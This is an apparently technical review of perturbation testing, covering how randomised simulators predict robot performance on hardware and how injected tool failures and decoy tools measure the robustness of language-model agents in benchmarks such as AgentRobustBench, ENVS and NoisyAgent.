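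In *DeepRacer*, Balaji, Mallya and colleagues (2019) trained a small camera-guided car in simulation and tested snapshots of its policy there with random action noise and varied starting points. They report that snapshots that did well in this test also drove well on real tracks. Since both the noise and the starting points changed, the result doesn't show how much the noise helped the test predict real driving.

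Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, used much more robot time, over 130 hours for 60 grasping policies. They scored each policy in simulated scenes with new random textures and lighting, then multiplied that score by a measure of how familiar real camera images were to the policy's network. The product ranked the policies better than either part alone. This supports testing on variations kept out of training, but these variations were visual and didn't change the dynamics. When the researchers repeated their robot tests, the two real rankings were similar but not identical, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.98 depending on the score.

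With fewer trials, the ranking measured on hardware is much less certain. If two policies succeed 70% and 80% of the time and each gets 20 attempts, the worse one scores higher about 18% of the time, and they tie about 11% of the time.

### Why the prediction can fail

The perturbations may leave out the error that matters on the robot. For example, simulated tests with randomised physics ranked two groups of policies for the humanoid TOCABI in the opposite order from tests of the robot on a soft gym mat. Changing mass or friction in the simulator did not make the floor sink under the robot's feet.

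A perturbed simulator also keeps any flaw in the nominal one that the tester hasn't changed. If the simulator wrongly allows sliding along walls, an agent that has learned to exploit this can still do so when its motors are noisy. The risk of overestimating performance on hardware is greatest when the same simulator is used to train, select and test policies, because each stage rewards behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors. Benchmarks such as the one by Chen and colleagues compare algorithms on simulated scores, so their rankings need to be checked on hardware before anyone uses them to choose a robot's controller.

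The sizes of the perturbations may also not match the conditions the robot will face. Benchmarks often change gravity by 10% to 40%, but it varies by only about 0.5% over the Earth's surface. Unless the change stands in for something else, such as a heavy load, the test rewards a tolerance the robot doesn't need. If the same test delays commands by 5 milliseconds and the real delay is 30, it also misses weaknesses that appear only at the longer delay.

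### Sizing perturbations from robot logs

A tester can choose the sizes by replaying a log of the robot's states and commands in the simulator. At each step, the program sets the simulator to the recorded state sₜ, applies the recorded command aₜ, and compares the result with what the robot did:

eₜ = recorded next state − simulated next state

The tester should correct the nominal simulator for errors that are the same in every log, model errors that stay constant within a session but differ between sessions as parameter shifts, and model the remaining error as per-step noise. Some of this remaining error comes from the sensors, and the tester can estimate that part by recording the robot at rest. If successive errors are correlated, the simulated noise should be too.

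To address the first kind of error, Li and colleagues replayed whole sequences of commands and tuned the simulated arm to match the recorded motion, much as Valassakis and colleagues had done. Li and colleagues took the commands and recorded motion from existing demonstrations, so they needed no new robot runs.

**Friction.** Suppose a simulator gives a sliding puck a friction coefficient of 0.15. In logs from five days, the real puck slows down at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 m/s². Dividing by gravity, 9.8 m/s², gives coefficients from 0.18 to 0.22, with an average of 0.20. The tester should first change the nominal value to 0.20. If the daily values follow a normal distribution, a 95% range for the next day is

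0.204 ± 2.78 × 0.016 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.16 to 0.25

where 0.016 is the standard deviation of the five values and 2.78 allows for there being so few. Since the friction stays roughly constant during a day, the program should draw it once per episode. A convenient choice of 30% either side of the original value would have covered 0.105 to 0.195, which includes only two of the five measurements.

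Suppose a joint starts to move 30 milliseconds after its target angle starts moving at 1 radian per second. To find out why, the tester can repeat the test at 2 radians per second. If the electronics cause the delay, it will still be 30 milliseconds. If dry friction holds the joint until the target is far enough ahead, the delay will fall to about 15 milliseconds, because the target gets that far ahead in half the time. In that case, adding a fixed delay to the simulator would be the wrong correction.

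The tester should hold some logs out of these calculations and check that their errors fall within the chosen ranges about as often as intended. The tester can also directly compare the policy's breaking points in simulation and on hardware. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) describes tests of a four-legged robot in which the researchers increased the delay, in simulation and on the real machine, to find the longest delay at which the policy could balance for more than 10 seconds.

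Recordings from real hardware can also help rank policies. In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) trained a second network to predict the next state in the randomised simulator used to train the policy, then measured its error on recordings of a real robot hand. A low error suggests that training covered the hand's real behaviour. In one run, the prediction error and the number of times the hand could turn a block both levelled off while the amount of randomisation kept growing.

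The method can still rank the wrong policy first. Among five policies trained with the algorithm SAC, the correlation between prediction error and real performance is −0.77, where −1 would be ideal. The policy with the lowest error averaged 17.3 successful rotations, while the best-performing policy averaged 30.7.

Estimating how often a single policy will succeed on hardware requires some real trials, but simulated trials can reduce the number needed. The tester runs the policy from the same starting positions in simulation and on hardware, measures the correlation ρ between the paired results, and uses many additional simulated runs to reduce the effect of unusually easy or hard positions. This lowers the number of real trials needed for a given precision by a fraction of about ρ². At ρ = 0.45, for example, 80 real trials give about the same precision as 100 would without the simulator.

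## Perturbing what tools and software return to language-model agents

Some language models act as agents that book flights, edit files or click through a desktop. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning in environments where every tool works. Testers keep a trained model's weights fixed and measure how many fewer tasks it completes when they open unexpected windows or make some of its tool calls fail.

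### Changes in the software and changes in the message

A language-model agent's action is a tool call (a tool's name and arguments), a click or a keystroke. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's intention, the tools' code and the condition of each service as a hidden state. The agent sees only the conversation, which includes the list of tools and the replies to earlier calls. The transition model executes each call and updates the hidden state.

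Suppose an agent calls a tool to book a flight and receives the reply "timed out". If the request never reached the airline, the transition has changed, because the same call would normally have made a booking. If the airline made the booking and only the reply was lost, the transition was normal but the agent's observation of it is wrong. The agent sees the same message in both cases, but trying again results in one booking in the first case and two in the second. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, therefore advise repeating a call after a timeout only when repetition is safe.

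| Event | Effect on the software | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The booking request never arrives | No booking | Transition |
| The reply gets lost | Normal booking | Observation only |
| The reply gives the wrong date | Normal booking | Observation only |
| A pop-up takes the keyboard focus | Typed text goes to the wrong window | Transition |
| The tool renames a parameter | It rejects the old form of the call | Transition |
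| The reply lists its fields in a new order | Normal booking | Observation only |

Papers often blur this distinction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for example, groups renamed parameters with reordered fields. Many papers also treat the conversation as part of the state, so any altered message counts as a changed transition. *Learning to Act under Noise* implements tool noise as a function applied to the tool's reply and leaves the software behind the tool unchanged.

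*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six failures that stop a tool call from running, such as timeouts and server errors, from three that let it run but return incomplete, outdated or false data. One small model, Qwen3-4B, completed 6% to 15% of tasks when calls were blocked and 21% to 34% when only the replies were altered.

The position of an error message also affects how agents respond. Woo and colleagues found that when a temporary error appeared in the tool's reply, as it usually does, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Restating the error in a new user message, with advice on what to do, raised success on one benchmark's explicit errors by 14 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A full description of such a test therefore includes the message's wording and position.

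### The four groups in AgentRobustBench

Zhou and colleagues took 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks and perturbed them in 22 ways. They tested 21 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The only closed model was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the results don't cover the strongest models of 2026. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy across all 21 models.

| Group | Types | What the tester changes | Average drop |
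|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Adds typos to the request, or rewords the request or the tool descriptions | 3 points |
| Action | 6 | Adds a second tool with the same name, or several similar tools | 15 points |
| Reward | 6 | Adds a decoy tool and misleading hints about cost or speed | 41 points |
| Transition | 6 | Replaces the reply to the first call with an error message | 29 points |

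The perturbations in the reward group don't change any rewards. In a typical case, the user asks for a cheap option, and the decoy has a name ending in "_Budget" although its description lists a higher cost. Models tend to rely on the name. In the terms used for robots, the decoy changes the agent's observations and available actions. A quarter of the unperturbed tasks come from a benchmark that has no reward versions, so the clean and perturbed scores cover different tasks, and the 41-point drop is less exact than it looks.

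The transition group uses the same 199 tasks as the clean test. The program intercepts the model's first call and returns a fixed message: a timeout, a rate limit, invalid credentials, a server error, an unreadable reply or one in the wrong format. The model then gets another turn. It earns full credit for a correct call and nothing for giving up.

This scoring rewards agents for persisting even when that is a mistake. Woo and colleagues class a denied permission as an error that the agent can't fix, so it should stop and tell the user. An agent that does this after the invalid-credentials message scores zero under Zhou and colleagues' rule. One of their tasks is to add a lunch to a calendar, and repeating the call after a timeout could add the lunch twice.

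Giving up seems to explain most of the drop in at least one model, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on clean examples with the ToolRL method. It failed 808 of 1,194 transition tests. In 428 of them it made a wrong call, and in 380 it made no call, often telling the user to try again later. The model fails 36% of the tasks even when nothing goes wrong, which would account for about 430 of the failures. That leaves about 378, close to the 380 in which it made no call.

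Larger models were not reliably better at recovering. Qwen3 solved 38% of the tasks after an error with either 8 billion or 32 billion parameters, although the larger model solved more of the clean tasks (75%, compared with 67%).

The ranking of weaknesses may differ on other benchmarks. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which covers office work and longer tasks across several applications, found that the main weaknesses varied between task environments. These weaknesses depended more on which part of the interaction the tester perturbed than on the type of perturbation.

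### Training on other perturbations

Zhou and colleagues then borrowed domain randomisation from robotics. They retrained the 3-billion-parameter model with the same code, but replaced the roughly 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones from the observation, action and reward groups. They left out transition errors so that the transition test would measure whether the training carried over to failures absent from its training data.

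| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | Clean tasks | After an error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning, perturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 points |

They report that training on perturbed examples closed about 27% of the transition gap, and attribute this to the model retrying more readily. The number of tests in which the model gave up fell from 380 to about 240. However, the first row of the table shows that training on clean examples had widened the gap by 8 points, so training on perturbed examples only returned it to its original size. The gap also widened in the other two models trained with ToolRL on clean examples. Even so, the model trained on perturbed examples is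 4 points more accurate after an error than the original model.

The drop in the reward group shrank from 45 to 33 points, while the drop in the action group didn't change. The confidence intervals account only for the choice of test tasks, not for variation between training runs.

### Two experiments with noisy training

Noisy training lowered scores in *ENVS* and raised them in *Learning to Act under Noise*, and the designs of the two experiments suggest why.

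*ENVS* uses live desktops, where a program changes the actual state by opening dialogs, moving windows or working in another application while the agent is busy. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ARPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

| Training | 300 clean tasks | 300 noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 20.3% |
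| ARPO, clean | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO, noisy | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| Search and imitation, clean | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| Search and imitation, noisy | 29.0% | 29.0% |

Clean ARPO's six-task lead in the noisy test could easily be chance. Even if the two agents disagreed on only 36 of the 300 tasks, the standard error would be six tasks. The 13-task lead in the clean test is firmer evidence that noise harmed the training. Noise made little difference to the paper's own method (last two rows), which first searches for successful attempts and then trains the model to imitate them.

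The method in *Learning to Act under Noise*, called NoisyAgent, trains the model with vague or inconsistent user requests and faulty tool replies. On simulated delivery tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters had these average success rates:

| Training | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| Clean only | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| NoisyAgent | 22.25% | 21.50% |
| NoisyAgent, noise of fixed difficulty | 21.50% | 20.00% |
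| NoisyAgent, noise in every attempt | 14.75% | 13.25% |

Training with noise in every attempt leaves the model worse than clean training does, as in *ENVS*. The full method adds noise to at most half of the attempts at each task and makes the noise harder only once the success rates on clean and noisy attempts are within 5 points of each other.

The gradual increase in difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference, because noisy ARPO had one too. It added no interruptions to tasks that the agent solved less than 10% of the time, and three to five to tasks that the agent solved at least half the time. In NoisyAgent, fixing the difficulty lowered the score in the noisy test by only 1.5 points, while removing the clean attempts lowered it by more than 8.

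Both methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same task and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. If all attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. With G attempts and a success probability p, the chance of a useful group is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

On a hard task, noise that lowers the success probability p from 0.10 to 0.05 reduces the chance that a group of eight attempts (G = 8) includes both successes and failures from 57% to 34%. On an easy task, noise that lowers p from 0.95 to 0.80 raises this chance from 34% to 83%. Noise can therefore make easy tasks more useful for training and hard tasks less useful. To protect the comparison between attempts, NoisyAgent keeps clean attempts and scores them separately from noisy ones. ARPO used the same interruptions for all eight attempts. It trained with up to five interruptions per attempt but tested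 with exactly one.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a travel-planning model was trained with tool calls that failed at random. Its score on a test without such failures barely changed when up to 5% of training calls failed, but fell clearly at 10%. The paper attributes this drop to the model completing too few tasks to learn from. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes the same loss of training signal when every attempt fails, and addresses it by starting new attempts from the point of the error.

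The two experiments differ in model, task, type of noise and number of attempts, so they can't prove that mixing in clean attempts would have rescued ARPO. Training ARPO with half of its attempts clean would test this directly. Some of NoisyAgent's gains may also be specific to its benchmarks, since its appendix lists tasks from those benchmarks as training data.

### Failure rates in place of physical limits

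The basic procedure is the same as in robotics. *ENVS* gives every model the same interruption at the same moment, just as a tester would give two robots the same gusts. It also matters here whether the perturbation is noise that changes at every step or a shift that lasts the whole episode. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues make 40% of calls fail at random, but never more than two in a row on one tool, so an agent that keeps retrying always gets the call through. They also block some tools for a whole episode, which makes retrying useless, so the agent has to find another tool or stop.

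Changes to tool and software responses have no natural scale, unlike changes to physical dynamics. A tester can make a robot's leg 10% heavier and check that real legs vary by that much, but no physical law limits how far an error message can depart from a normal reply, so designers set their own rules. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) requires failures to be disruptive but recoverable. *ENVS* requires that the noise not type into windows it didn't open or touch files that the scoring program checks, and that the agent be able to recover within a few actions.

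These rules keep a task solvable, but they don't make the failures realistic. Zhou and colleagues link their perturbations to problems that users reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The reports show that such failures happen, but not how often. Some real failures were also harder to detect than the simulated ones. In the report behind the timeout test, the software had no time limit and the agent waited forever. The tested models instead promptly receive a message that the call timed out.

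Logs can show how often tool calls fail when no failures are injected. In *EmailBench* (2026), a set of office tasks without injected failures, between 0.3% and 6% of calls failed, depending on the model. Some of these failures may be the models' own mistakes, and benchmark runs differ from real use, but the rates are far below the 40% in *Bench2Robust* and the 100% for first calls in *AgentRobustBench*. If only 6% of first calls failed in *AgentRobustBench*, the average drop of 29 points on its short tasks would shrink to less than 2.

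Longer tasks give failures more chances to occur. When Chen and colleagues lowered the failure rate to 5%, Qwen3-4B still completed only 53% of customer-service tasks, compared with 64% without failures. But failed calls don't always determine whether a task succeeds. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents encountered tool errors at similar rates in completed and failed tasks.

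A realistic test needs to reproduce how failures cluster as well as their average rate. If a service is down for one hour in every hundred, 1% of calls fail, but a retry one second after a failed call will almost certainly fail too. Besides the failure rate, the tester needs to extract from the logs how long outages last and how often an operation took effect even though the agent received an error.
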